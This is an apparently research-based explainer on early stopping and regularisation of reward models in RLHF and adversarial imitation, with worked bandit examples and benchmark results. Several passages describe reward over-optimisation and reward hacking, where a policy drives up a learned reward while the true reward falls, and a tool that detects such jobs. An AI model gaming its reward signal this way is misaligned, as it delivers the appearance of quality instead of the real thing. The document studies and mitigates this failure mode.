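# Early stopping of a learned reward model during policy-gradient training, and its effect on the policy

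## What is being trained, and what does "early stopping" mean here?

Reinforcement learning trains a model, called the policy, by trial and error. The policy gives a probability to each action in each state, and a training algorithm raises the probability of actions that bring in more reward. In a video game, the reward can be the score. For many tasks, such as a robot scrambling an egg, nobody can write a formula for the reward. Designers then train a second network, the reward model, on human judgments of behaviour and use its output as the reward for training the policy. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

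Two networks are in training, the reward model and the policy, and each has its own stopping point. In ordinary machine learning, "early stopping" means ending training before the training loss reaches its minimum, usually to keep the network from memorising its training data. When a policy is trained on a reward model's output, the phrase is ambiguous, and researchers have used it for quite different things.

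*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a field in which automatic checks (the right answer to a mathematics problem, a unit test for code) have replaced learned rewards as the default for language models and tolerate much longer training. Preference-based reward models are still used where no program can check the answer; the paper's two cases are clinical counselling and creative writing. Even there, an alternative is to have another language model apply a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Some recipes combine automatic checks with learned rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the DeepSeek R1 recipe, whose last stage uses both checkable reasoning problems and preference reward models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann,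 Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists uses of learned rewards outside language, in image generation, continuous control, games and robotics.

### The joint training loop

Most later work is based on a training loop that Christiano, Leike and colleagues built for simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). The loop starts with a policy with random weights. As the policy acts, the software records trajectories, which are sequences of observations and actions. It cuts them into clips of one to two seconds and shows a person two at a time. The person picks the better clip, declares a tie, or says the two can't be compared, in which case the software discards the pair.

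The reward model then takes gradient steps to predict those choices. Meanwhile, the policy keeps acting, with the reward model's current prediction as its reward at every time step, and training adjusts its weights to increase that reward. This changes the policy's behavior, and therefore the clips that the person compares next.

These processes run asynchronously. On Atari, the reward model processed roughly one label for every ten steps of the policy's training. Before the policy began to learn, the reward model was trained for 200 passes over 500 comparisons of random play, because a policy that trains on an untrained reward model may permanently learn bad behavior. After that, the labeling rate fell roughly in proportion to $5\times10^6/(T+5\times10^6)$, where $T$ is the number of frames so far. The rate is half its initial value at five million frames and one eleventh of it at the end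 of a 50-million-frame run. The schedule is a compromise between having a good reward model from the start and still having labels left for the states that the policy reaches later.

The reward was the average of three separately trained networks, and the software gave priority to showing people the pairs on which the three disagreed most. In the robotics tasks, the method with 700 labels nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. On Atari, with 5,500 human labels, the results were more mixed.

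Language-model teams usually collect comparisons, then fit the reward model, then train the policy. They may then repeat these steps, a process that *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulates. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the generic algorithm as alternating between reward learning and policy training, and note that the changing reward makes it harder for the policy to learn.

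### From comparisons to a reward

A comparison is not a number, so the fit needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for ranking from pairwise contests. Write $c^1$ and $c^2$ for two clips of equal length, $s^i_t$ and $a^i_t$ for the state and action at step $t$ of clip $i$, and $r_\phi$ for the reward model with weights $\phi$. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

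$$P_\phi(c^1 \succ c^2)=\frac{\exp\sum_t r_\phi(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t r_\phi(s^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t r_\phi(s^2_t,a^2_t)}.$$

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two sums. If they are equal, the prediction is 50%; a difference of 1 gives the higher sum about 73%, and a difference of 3 about 95%. Chess ratings work the same way. Adding a constant to every reward changes no prediction, so comparisons cannot determine where zero lies. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the rewards to zero mean and constant spread before using them to train the policy.

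The fit minimises the cross-entropy between predictions and choices:

$$L(\phi)=-\sum_{(c^1,c^2,\mu)\in\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mu(1)\log P_\phi(c^1\succ c^2)+\mu(2)\log P_\phi(c^2\succ c^1)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of labelled pairs, and $\mu$ is the label, which puts all its weight on the preferred clip, or half on each for a tie. The loss is large when the model gave a low probability to the person's choice. The 2017 version also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

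For a language model the "clip" is a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$. With $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the loss on a single pair shrinks to

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c)-r_\phi(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns a difference in score into a probability.

### From a reward to a change in the policy

The policy, with weights $\theta$, assigns probability $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ to action $a$ in state $s$. Its objective $J(\theta)$ is the expected sum of rewards along a trajectory, where a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. A policy-gradient method estimates which way to move $\theta$ so that $J$ goes up. In the form that appears in *Finite-Time Analysis of Fully Decentralized Single-Timescale Actor-Critic* (2022), the gradient is

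$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_\theta},\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[A_{\pi_\theta}(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\Big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over states $s$, drawn as often as the policy visits them ($d_{\pi_\theta}$, defined below), and over the actions the policy takes there. The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the direction in weight space that makes action $a$ more likely. The advantage $A_{\pi_\theta}(s,a)=Q_{\pi_\theta}(s,a)-V_{\pi_\theta}(s)$ scales this direction, and its sign determines whether the update follows or reverses it. $Q$ is the expected return after taking $a$ in $s$ and following the policy from then on, and $V$ is the expected return from $s$ when the policy also chooses the first action. The update therefore makes an action more likely if it does better than the policy's average in that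 state, and less likely if it does worse.

Many language-model recipes estimate the advantage more crudely. Baldo and colleagues sampled 16 responses for each prompt and estimated each response's advantage as its reward minus the mean reward of the 16.

The formula contains no derivative of the environment. Lambert derives it from the probability of a whole trajectory, which is the probability of the starting state multiplied by the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each next state. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Only the policy's terms contain $\theta$, so the others vanish on differentiation. A program can therefore estimate the gradient by running the policy and averaging the results, without a model of the environment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly notes that the theorem removes the need to differentiate the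 state distribution.

In joint training, the rewards inside $Q$ and $V$ come from $r_\phi$. Under the formula, reward model errors in states the policy never reaches have no effect on the update. $J$ is also defined for a particular reward, so when $\phi$ changes, any gradient computed before the change is for the previous objective.

### The state distribution depends on the policy

How often does a policy visit a state? The definition in *On the Global Optimum Convergence of Momentum-based Policy Gradient* (2021) counts every visit and discounts the later ones:

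$$d_\pi(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{h=0}^{\infty}\gamma^h\,\mathbb{P}(s_h=s\mid\pi).$$

Here $\mathbb{P}(s_h=s\mid\pi)$ is the probability that the policy is in state $s$ at step $h$, given the distribution of starting states, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes $d_\pi(s)$ sum to one over states. Multiplying $d_\pi(s)$ by $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the distribution over state-action pairs, $\nu_\pi(s,a)=d_\pi(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)$.

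A toy example shows how strongly $\pi$ affects which states are visited. An agent starts at a junction, goes left with probability $p$ or right with probability $1-p$, and then stays in the room it enters. The formula gives the left room a weight of $\gamma p$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $p=0.01$, that is about 1% of all visits. Suppose the reward model scores the left room well, and training raises $p$ to 0.99. The left room's weight is now about 98%, although the environment hasn't changed. A reward model fitted to clips from the early policy has been trained on very little data from the room where the later policy spends most of its time.

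*The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that, in practice, most policy-gradient methods count visits without the discount, which biases the gradient estimate and brings it closer to maximising average reward. The weighting still depends on the policy in the same way.

For language models, whether the state distribution $d_\pi$ changes with the policy depends on what counts as an action. Prompts come from a dataset, and in the standard single-turn set-up a response does not determine the next prompt. If the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action, $d_\pi$ stays fixed and only $\pi(y\mid x)$ changes. If each token is an action, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and $d_\pi$ changes as it does for a robot. In both cases the joint distribution $\nu_\pi$ shifts, and the reward model has to score samples from it.

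### The penalty for moving away

Language-model training normally adds a term that limits this shift. The policy begins as a competent pretrained model, and a frozen copy of it, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, serves as an anchor. In the notation used here, the objective that Lambert gives becomes

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

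The outer average runs over prompts $x$ and the inner one over the policy's responses $y$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that are unlikely under the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for this divergence. For example, if a response has a probability of one in a thousand under the reference and one in ten under the policy, the log-ratio is about 4.6. At $\beta=0.1$, that response needs 0.46 more reward to offset the penalty.

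The 2017 loop had no such anchor. Its policies started from random weights, so there was no good starting policy to stay close to. It relied on fresh comparisons to keep the reward model accurate on the behavior the policy produced, and on an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the choice of action varied. Christiano and colleagues tuned that bonus for the robotics tasks because a policy can explore too little when its reward is changing.

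### Three practices under one name

The first possible meaning of "early stopping" is ending the reward model's training before its loss is as low as it could go. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) uses the term for the common practice of training a reward model for only one or two epochs (an epoch is one pass through the data). Lambert says the most common practice is a single epoch. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of why RLHF makes responses longer, trained reward models until accuracy on held-out comparisons stopped rising, which also usually took one or two epochs. When the reward model and policy are trained together, the equivalent is a cap on the number of gradient steps the reward model takes between policy updates.

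The 2017 loop is not a clean example of early stopping, because the reward model kept training throughout the policy's training. Christiano and colleagues held out a fraction $1/e$ (about 37%) of the data for each network, but they used it to set the strength of a penalty on large weights, so that the held-out loss stayed between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. This penalty restrains overfitting, much as early stopping would.

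Freezing the reward model is a separate decision. It means giving the model no further updates, whether or not it is well fitted, while the policy continues to train against it. This departs from the normal loop in control experiments with joint training, but it is close to the default for language models, where teams mostly carry out the steps one after another (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The risk is over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the true reward falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes training on a fixed reward model as improving the true reward only for an initial period.

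Stopping the fit of a reward model early and freezing the model are separate choices. A typical language-model run does both, fitting the network for one epoch and then freezing it for all of policy training. A joint run with a cap on steps stops the fits early but never freezes the network. One can also fit a network to convergence and then freeze it, or freeze only the data by collecting all the comparisons at the start and continuing to fit the network to them. Experiments on the effect of "stopping" the reward model are hard to compare unless it is clear which of these they did.

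"Early stopping" can also mean ending the policy's training before over-optimisation damages the policy, or going back to an earlier checkpoint. *EvalStop* (2026) automates this for platforms that run many training jobs at once, ending a job when its scores on downstream evaluations show over-optimisation. On a simulated mix of healthy and reward-hacking jobs, 98% of the jobs it flagged were reward hacking, and it wrongly flagged 1.5% of the healthy ones. It has not yet been tested on real training records. When Baldo and colleagues trained a counselling model on the reward model alone, its best checkpoint scored 3.69 on an external benchmark and its last, at step 200, scored 3.37. Stopping at the best checkpoint would have avoided that drop. Stopping the policy limits the harm from a poor reward model, but it doesn't improve the reward model or address why it is poor.

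### Moving inputs and a moving target

In joint training, the reward changes from one policy update to the next for two possible reasons, which need different treatment.

With preferences, the correct label for a given pair of clips stays the same throughout training. If a person prefers the clip in which the robot stays upright, that remains true whatever the policy does later. The pairs being compared do change, because they come from the policy's own behaviour. Casper and colleagues describe a loop in which the reward model shapes the policy and the policy determines the data that the reward model learns from. They also point out that people's preferences drift. In addition, a network of limited size may change its score for an old clip when training on new pairs changes the same weights. Even so, an old comparison remains a true record of what someone preferred. On Atari, the reward model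 trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, but the older ones were discarded to give enough weight to new behaviour, not because they had become wrong.

A reward learned from demonstrations often works otherwise. The reward model is a discriminator, a classifier that separates an expert's behaviour from the policy's, and the policy earns reward for behaviour that passes as the expert's. Now the correct answer itself depends on the policy. Suppose the classifier sees equal amounts of both. By Bayes' rule, the right probability that a state-action pair came from the expert $E$ is

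$$\frac{\nu_E(s,a)}{\nu_E(s,a)+\nu_\pi(s,a)}.$$

If the pair makes up 2% of the expert's behaviour and 0.5% of the policy's, the right answer is 0.8. The policy earns reward for the pair, so it produces the pair more often, until the pair makes up 2% of its behaviour too. The right answer is then 0.5, although the expert's demonstrations have not changed and no label was wrong.

Value functions, the networks that estimate $V$ in reinforcement learning, already had targets of this kind. Lambert contrasts them with reward models that learn from fixed labels, since a value function's targets come from the current policy's behaviour and change with it. Policy-gradient methods had also coped with a moving reward before 2017, which is why Christiano and colleagues chose them. They cited Ho and Ermon's 2016 work on adversarial imitation as a precedent, since the reward there comes from a discriminator.

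The difference matters most when the updates stop. A frozen preference model stays as accurate as before on the clips it learned from, but is less reliable on behaviour that was not in its training data. A frozen discriminator goes out of date even on pairs it once classified perfectly. In the example, it would keep rewarding 0.8 after the answer had changed to 0.5.

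## Why is a reward model fitted to preferences stopped before it converges?

A reward model that trains for too long gets worse at predicting comparisons it has not seen. In their 2022 work on training language models to follow instructions, Ouyang and colleagues found that the loss on held-out comparisons could start to rise after one epoch, according to *Iterative Data Smoothing* by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao saw the same rise in their own reward models after one or two epochs.

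The held-out loss can rise just because the reward model has become overconfident, even if it ranks as many pairs correctly as before. This happens because the loss depends on the size of the score gap between two responses as well as its sign. If a model ranks 70% of held-out pairs correctly and always separates the two responses by 1 point, its average loss is 0.61. If further training stretches every gap to 5 points without changing any ranking, the average loss rises to 1.51. The loss on each correctly ranked pair falls by only about 0.3, while the loss on each incorrectly ranked pair rises from 1.3 to 5.0.

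### One epoch or two?

*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, describes one epoch as common practice, as Lambert still does in 2026. It also lists several recent recipes that got strong results from two or more epochs, and reports its own comparison on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The scores below are averages over six kinds of test, most of which require the reward model to score the one good response above three others.

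| Starting model | Training comparisons | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu, 270,000 | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu, 270,000 | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu, 270,000 | $2\times10^{-5}$ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Skywork, 80,000 | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Tulu, 270,000 | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

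At the two lower learning rates, a second epoch raised the score every time, by 0.3 to 3.5 points. A third epoch then lowered it every time, and for the Qwen model the drop was larger than the gain from the second. At the highest rate, every extra epoch lowered the score. The number of epochs is therefore only a rough measure of how closely a model has been fitted, since the size of each step matters too. Most of the six tests measure only ranking, so it is hard to tell from the averages whether a model has become overconfident.

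The developers then trained policies with PPO on 17 of their reward models. Twelve of these came from the same model family as the policy and had trained on similar prompts. The developers had deliberately trained three of the twelve on reversed preferences. The other nine had benchmark scores ranging from 49.8 to 68.7, but their policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7 on downstream tests. Even the weakest of the nine, trained for three epochs at the highest learning rate, produced a policy that scored 60.2.

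PPO did respond to worse rewards. The three reward models trained on reversed preferences led to policy scores of 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0. Reward models from another family, or with unfamiliar training prompts, led to scores of 54.5 to 58.5, although one of these models had the highest benchmark score of all 17. In these runs, how well the reward model matched the policy seems to have mattered more than the number of epochs. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn more generally in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that a reward model's accuracy may not match its performance in reinforcement learning, which makes accuracy a doubtful guide to when to stop training.

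### How one unlucky comparison spoils a full fit

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao explain the overfitting with a bandit, a problem with a single state. The policy picks one of several actions, called arms, and the reward model is a table with one number for each arm. Arm 1 has a true reward of 1, and arms 2 and 3 have a true reward of 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, arm 1 wins 73% of its comparisons against either of the others. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of arms 1 and 2, but only one comparison of arms 1 and 3.

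Arm 1 wins about 731 of the 1,000 comparisons with arm 2, so a full fit puts its reward above arm 2's by $\log(731/269)=1.0$, which is the true gap. For the pair compared only once, the loss is $-\log\sigma(g)$, where $g$ is the winner's reward minus the loser's. This loss keeps falling as $g$ grows and has no minimum, so fitting to convergence pushes the gap towards infinity, whichever arm won.

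With probability 0.73, arm 1 wins and arm 3's learned reward falls towards minus infinity. The policy then picks the right arm, but the reward model has still overfitted, because it assigns zero probability to arm 3 winning when arm 3 would win 27% of new comparisons. With probability 0.27, arm 3 wins, its learned reward ends up infinitely far above arm 1's, and the policy learns to choose an arm whose true reward is zero.

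The general theorem covers any dataset of more than 500 comparisons. For each size $n$, there is a three-arm problem in which the rare pair makes up $1/n$ of the comparisons on average. The pair appears exactly once with probability at least 0.36, and the wrong arm then wins that comparison with probability at least 0.26. So with probability at least 0.09, the fully fitted model's expected loss exceeds the true reward's by an arbitrarily large amount.

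The 9% risk grows with the number of rarely compared arms. If ten worthless arms were each compared with arm 1 once, there would be a 96% chance that at least one of them would win.

If the distribution over pairs is fixed, a larger dataset includes more comparisons of the rare pairs, and the fitted rewards converge to the true ones as it grows. In language-model data, however, a given response typically appears in only one comparison or a few. But a neural network uses the same weights for all responses, so it can learn about a rare response from similar ones. The tabular example, which stores a separate number for each response, may therefore exaggerate the danger. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao also acknowledge that bias in the preference data may contribute to overfitting, alongside the random variation that their example isolates.

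### What a single gradient step learns

*Iterative Data Smoothing* explains why stopping early would help in the most extreme case, where the fit stops after one gradient step on the whole dataset. Here $r_k$ denotes the fitted reward of arm $k$, $n_+(k)$ and $n_-(k)$ the numbers of comparisons it won and lost, and $n$ the size of the dataset.

All rewards start at zero, so the model begins by predicting 50% for every comparison. When arm $k$ wins a comparison, the derivative of that comparison's loss with respect to $r_k$ is $-(1-\sigma(0))=-\tfrac12$. When arm $k$ loses, the derivative is $+\tfrac12$. Averaging over the dataset and taking one step of size $\alpha$ gives

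$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_k}=-\frac{n_+(k)-n_-(k)}{2n},\qquad r_k=\frac{\alpha}{2n}\big(n_+(k)-n_-(k)\big).$$

The theorem as printed omits the factor $1/(2n)$, but this is the same for every arm and does not affect their order.

After one step, then, an arm's reward is proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the unlucky case, arm 1 has 731 wins and 270 losses, a net of +461. Arm 2 has a net of −462, and arm 3's one lucky win gives it a net of only +1, so the policy picks arm 1.

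Zhu, Jordan and Jiao compare early stopping to pessimism, the practice of lowering the estimated reward of options with little data. The likeness is only partial, because an arm with few comparisons stays close to its starting value of zero, which is below the winners but above the losers. In this example, arm 3 ranks well above arm 2, although both have a true reward of 0.

One step is also much less than one epoch, which takes about 2,100 steps for 270,000 comparisons at the batch size of 128 used in the paper's language-model experiments. Still, the three-arm example can show why a longer fit may be safe, using a calculation that isn't in the paper. Suppose the fit takes steps of size 1 on the average loss over all 1,001 comparisons. The gap between arms 1 and 2 reaches 95% of its true value after about six steps. In the unlucky case, arm 3 needs about 600 steps to overtake arm 1, because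 its single comparison contributes so little to each update. A fit that stops between those two points has learned the well-measured gap and still ranks arm 1 first.

### What early stopping costs

The same arithmetic reveals a cost, again in a derivation that is not in the paper. Add a fourth arm with a true reward of 2, and let it meet arm 1 only ten times. It should win about seven of those comparisons. In the unlucky case, the data then look like this, with arm 1 as the zero point for the full fit:

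| Arm | True reward | Comparisons | Net wins | Reward after a full fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,011 | +457 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1,000 | −462 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | +1 | +∞ |
| 4 | 2 | 10 | +4 | +0.85 |

After one step, arm 1 leads arm 4 by 457 to 4, although arm 4 is worth twice as much. Arm 4 would still be behind with ten wins out of ten, because net wins depend on how often an arm appeared as well as on how good it is. A fit stopped this early therefore favours behaviour that was common when people made the comparisons, and can overlook better behaviour that the policy had only just begun to try.

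The full fit makes good use of the ten comparisons, but it also ranks arm 3 above every other arm. The ten comparisons favour arm 4 about 90% of the time. Over many datasets drawn this way, a policy that follows the full fit gets an average true reward of about 1.4, with a 27% chance of getting nothing. The one-step fit leads to a reward of 1 every time. Stopping after one step therefore makes the reward more reliable here but lowers its average. If the rare arms were mostly bad, stopping after one step would make the reward both more reliable and higher on average.

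An intermediate stopping point does better than either. With steps of size 1, arm 4 overtakes arm 1 after about 125 steps, and arm 3 takes the lead after about 1,750. Stopping anywhere between those points gives the policy the best arm, even in the unlucky case. But that interval is hard to find when the true rewards are unknown. The usual method is to check the reward model against held-out comparisons, but a held-out set drawn the same way as the training data would contain very few comparisons with arm 4 and probably none with arm 3.

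### Stopping at the lowest held-out loss

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao tested this guide on small language models in 2024. They needed a known true reward, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They used these scores to relabel a dataset of comparisons about helpful and harmless answers, drawing each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability. Then they fitted reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters to the new labels. From each fit they kept the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss and used PPO to train a 125-million-parameter policy on it.

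Even with the checkpoint that had the lowest held-out loss, the policy over-optimised the reward model within a few thousand steps. That checkpoint did best on comparisons like those in the training data, but this did not guarantee that it would accurately score the responses the policy later produced.

The weak KL penalty probably made the decline worse. Its coefficient was 0.001, so a response a hundred times more likely under the policy than under the reference model needed less than 0.005 of extra reward to offset the penalty. A stronger penalty might have delayed the decline. The result is good evidence that early stopping on fixed data is not enough by itself, but weaker evidence about how soon a policy with a stronger penalty would decline.

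In a second experiment on comparisons of summaries, the reward models' held-out accuracy barely fell with longer training. Reward models trained with the ordinary method and with the method described next differed only slightly in loss and accuracy, but the policies trained on them differed substantially in true reward.

### Replacing hard labels with soft ones

The method that Zhu, Jordan and Jiao propose changes the labels during training. After each epoch, the label $y_i$ of comparison $i$ moves part of the way towards the reward model's own prediction $P_\phi$:

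$$y_i\leftarrow(1-\beta_y)\,y_i+\beta_y\,P_\phi(c_i^1\succ c_i^2).$$

The rate $\beta_y$ is separate from the coefficient of the KL penalty. In the language-model experiments, $\beta_y$ was 0.7. At that rate, if a person preferred the first response and the reward model gives that choice a probability of 60%, the label goes from 1 to 0.72.

Gradually moving the labels towards the model's predictions affects frequent and rare comparisons differently. For a pair with many comparisons, the reward gap grows quickly and settles near the value implied by the observed win rate while the labels are still close to their original values. For a pair with one comparison, the gap is still near zero when the labels start to change. The model therefore predicts about 50%, the label drifts towards one half, and training no longer pushes the gap towards infinity.

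In the experiments with soft labels, the held-out loss kept falling until the fit converged, and the policy's true reward kept growing under PPO. Soft labels do not remove the need to stop, though. In theory, the rewards and labels both stop changing only when every reward is equal and every label is one half, so a fit that ran long enough would erase everything it had learned.

The guarantee for well-compared pairs holds only if training ends while $\beta_y$ times the training time is still much less than 1. The language-model runs used $\beta_y = 0.7$ per epoch, so after the first update each label consists mostly of the model's own predictions, and the guarantee does not cover these runs. At the end of each epoch, the implementation also went back to the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which is a form of early stopping.

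Zhu, Jordan and Jiao tried a variant that keeps the labels unchanged and gives less weight to comparisons the model is unsure about. It is better in theory because, with unlimited data, the true reward is one of the points where training can settle. In preliminary tests with limited data, however, it overfitted and did worse than the original.

Explicit pessimism subtracts more from the rewards of arms that have fewer comparisons. In a simulated bandit with 60 comparisons and 10 or 20 arms, it still overfitted and led to over-optimisation, as the ordinary fit did. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao suggest that this happened because the rewards were unbounded. In the three-arm example, subtracting a finite amount from an infinite reward changes nothing. Their simulation used only one random seed, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

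### Penalties on large rewards

Another option is to change the loss so that it has a finite minimum. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 by penalizing large weights, adjusting the penalty to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. The lower limit matters too, because a ratio very close to 1 can mean that the penalty is preventing the model from learning patterns in the data. A target ratio also suits joint training better than a fixed number of epochs, since the dataset keeps growing and the right penalty strength changes with it. In some tasks they also used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

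In the four-arm example, such a penalty acts much like early stopping. Adding $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k r_k^2$ to the summed loss and running the fit to convergence puts arm 4 first in the unlucky case for any $\lambda$ between about 0.6 and 6.7. A smaller $\lambda$ puts arm 3 first, and a larger one puts arm 1 first. These are the same three outcomes as before, with a weak penalty corresponding to a long fit. Somebody still has to choose $\lambda$, but the fit now has an end point, so continuing to train does no further damage. In a real network the penalty applies to the weights rather than directly to the rewards, so the correspondence is looser.

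Christiano and colleagues' assumption that 10% of answers are random has a more limited effect. It keeps the predicted probability of any choice at 5% or more, so no single comparison can add more than $-\log 0.05=3.0$ to the loss. This limits how much extreme overconfidence can raise the held-out loss. It doesn't correct the ranking in the three-arm example, because the loss on arm 3's lucky win still falls as the gap grows.

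Researchers use similar safeguards in recent fits that resemble the bandit's table. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) ranks small groups of attempts by software-engineering agents, giving each attempt its own Bradley-Terry score and penalising the squared scores. A group of eight has at most 20 comparisons. Without the penalty, an attempt that won all its comparisons would have no finite score.

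*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) reports that the ordinary Bradley-Terry model overfits severely when comparisons are scarce. The paper's alternative improves its fit through repeated updates, but it also overfit after too many of them. To prevent this, the paper uses a stopping rule based on ten-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model to nine tenths of the data and tests it on the rest. Part of the improvement seems to come from treating players as tied when the data cannot separate them, much as soft labels do with rare pairs.

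### When the reward model learns the wrong thing

All of these methods limit how strongly the reward model reacts to scarce or noisy data. They work less well against patterns that are common in the data but have nothing to do with quality. Suppose that longer responses win 55% of 100,000 comparisons, only because raters tend to confuse length with effort. Longer responses then have 10,000 more wins than losses, and a reward model stopped after a few steps will have learned to reward length before almost anything else.

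In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) regard such patterns as the central problem and argue that earlier remedies, including soft labels, don't address it directly. Their reward model compresses each response into an internal representation and computes the reward from that. They train the representation to keep as much information as possible about which response people preferred, and as little as possible about the response otherwise, an approach called an information bottleneck.

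Miao and colleagues report that policies trained on this reward model consistently beat those trained on a standard one, with GPT-4 as the judge. However, if length really does predict the raters' choices, the bottleneck can't be expected to remove it, because the training objective treats it as relevant information. The method should work best on features that predict little or nothing about those choices outside the training set.

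Another approach accounts for how clear each preference is, since the usual label records which response won but not by how much. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) argues that ignoring this distance can lead to overfitting, especially on noisy data, and proposes margins that adapt to each comparison. The simplest margin loss subtracts a fixed amount from the score gap and still has no finite minimum, so it would also need a stopping rule or a penalty.

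### Fits that need thousands of epochs

Some reward models are fitted to preferences for many epochs. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) learned the reward for a delivery vehicle on a small grid. They trained for 30,000 epochs when they assumed that people compare the total reward of two clips, as in the standard loss. They had at most about 1,800 comparisons per dataset, and sometimes fewer than 450. But their reward was a weighted sum of a few features, such as the road surface or the presence of a coin, so they had many comparisons for each weight. The theorem about the three-arm bandit instead concerns the case where the number of comparisons is similar to the number of quantities to estimate.

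Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used what they call early stopping in one case, for a different reason. In that case they assumed that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far its decisions fall short of the best possible ones. Knox and colleagues found in 2022 that the training loss tends to go up and down in cycles when a reward model is fitted this way, so the final model may be worse than an earlier one even on its own training data. This is probably because the best possible decisions depend on the current reward estimate, so each update changes the standard that the next one uses. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues followed the 2022 procedure and kept the reward model with the lowest training loss from the whole run. This guards against stopping at a bad point in the cycle but doesn't protect against overfitting, because the choice depends only on the training data.

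## Why is a reward learned from demonstrations kept from becoming too accurate?

Like a preference model, a discriminator can memorise its training data. It can also classify everything correctly, which leaves the policy nothing to learn from.

The standard method for learning a reward from demonstrations is GAIL, from *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016). The learner gets a fixed set of expert trajectories and no reward signal, and it can't ask the expert for more. The simplest approach is behavioural cloning, which trains the policy to predict the expert's action in each state. Small errors then carry the policy into states the expert never visited, where it makes larger ones. Older methods that infer a reward from the demonstrations avoid this, but many have to run reinforcement learning again for each candidate reward. GAIL instead alternates between updating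 the reward and updating the policy.

### The objective

Let $D(s,a)$ be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. In the notation of the first section, the objective is

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\nu_E}\big[\log D(s,a)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\nu_\pi}\big[\log(1-D(s,a))\big]-\lambda H(\pi).$$

*Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) writes the first two terms this way. The version in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes the last term, which favours policies with varied actions. Some papers, including Ho and Ermon's, use $D$ for the probability that a pair did *not* come from the expert, which reverses the signs in the reward formulas.

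A single pair contributes $\nu_E\log D+\nu_\pi\log(1-D)$ to the discriminator's objective. Setting the derivative $\nu_E/D-\nu_\pi/(1-D)$ to zero gives

$$D^*(s,a)=\frac{\nu_E(s,a)}{\nu_E(s,a)+\nu_\pi(s,a)},\qquad \frac{D^*}{1-D^*}=\frac{\nu_E}{\nu_\pi}.$$

This is the fraction that Bayes' rule gave in the first section. The second form gives the odds that a pair came from the expert, which are four to one if the expert produces that pair four times as often as the policy does.

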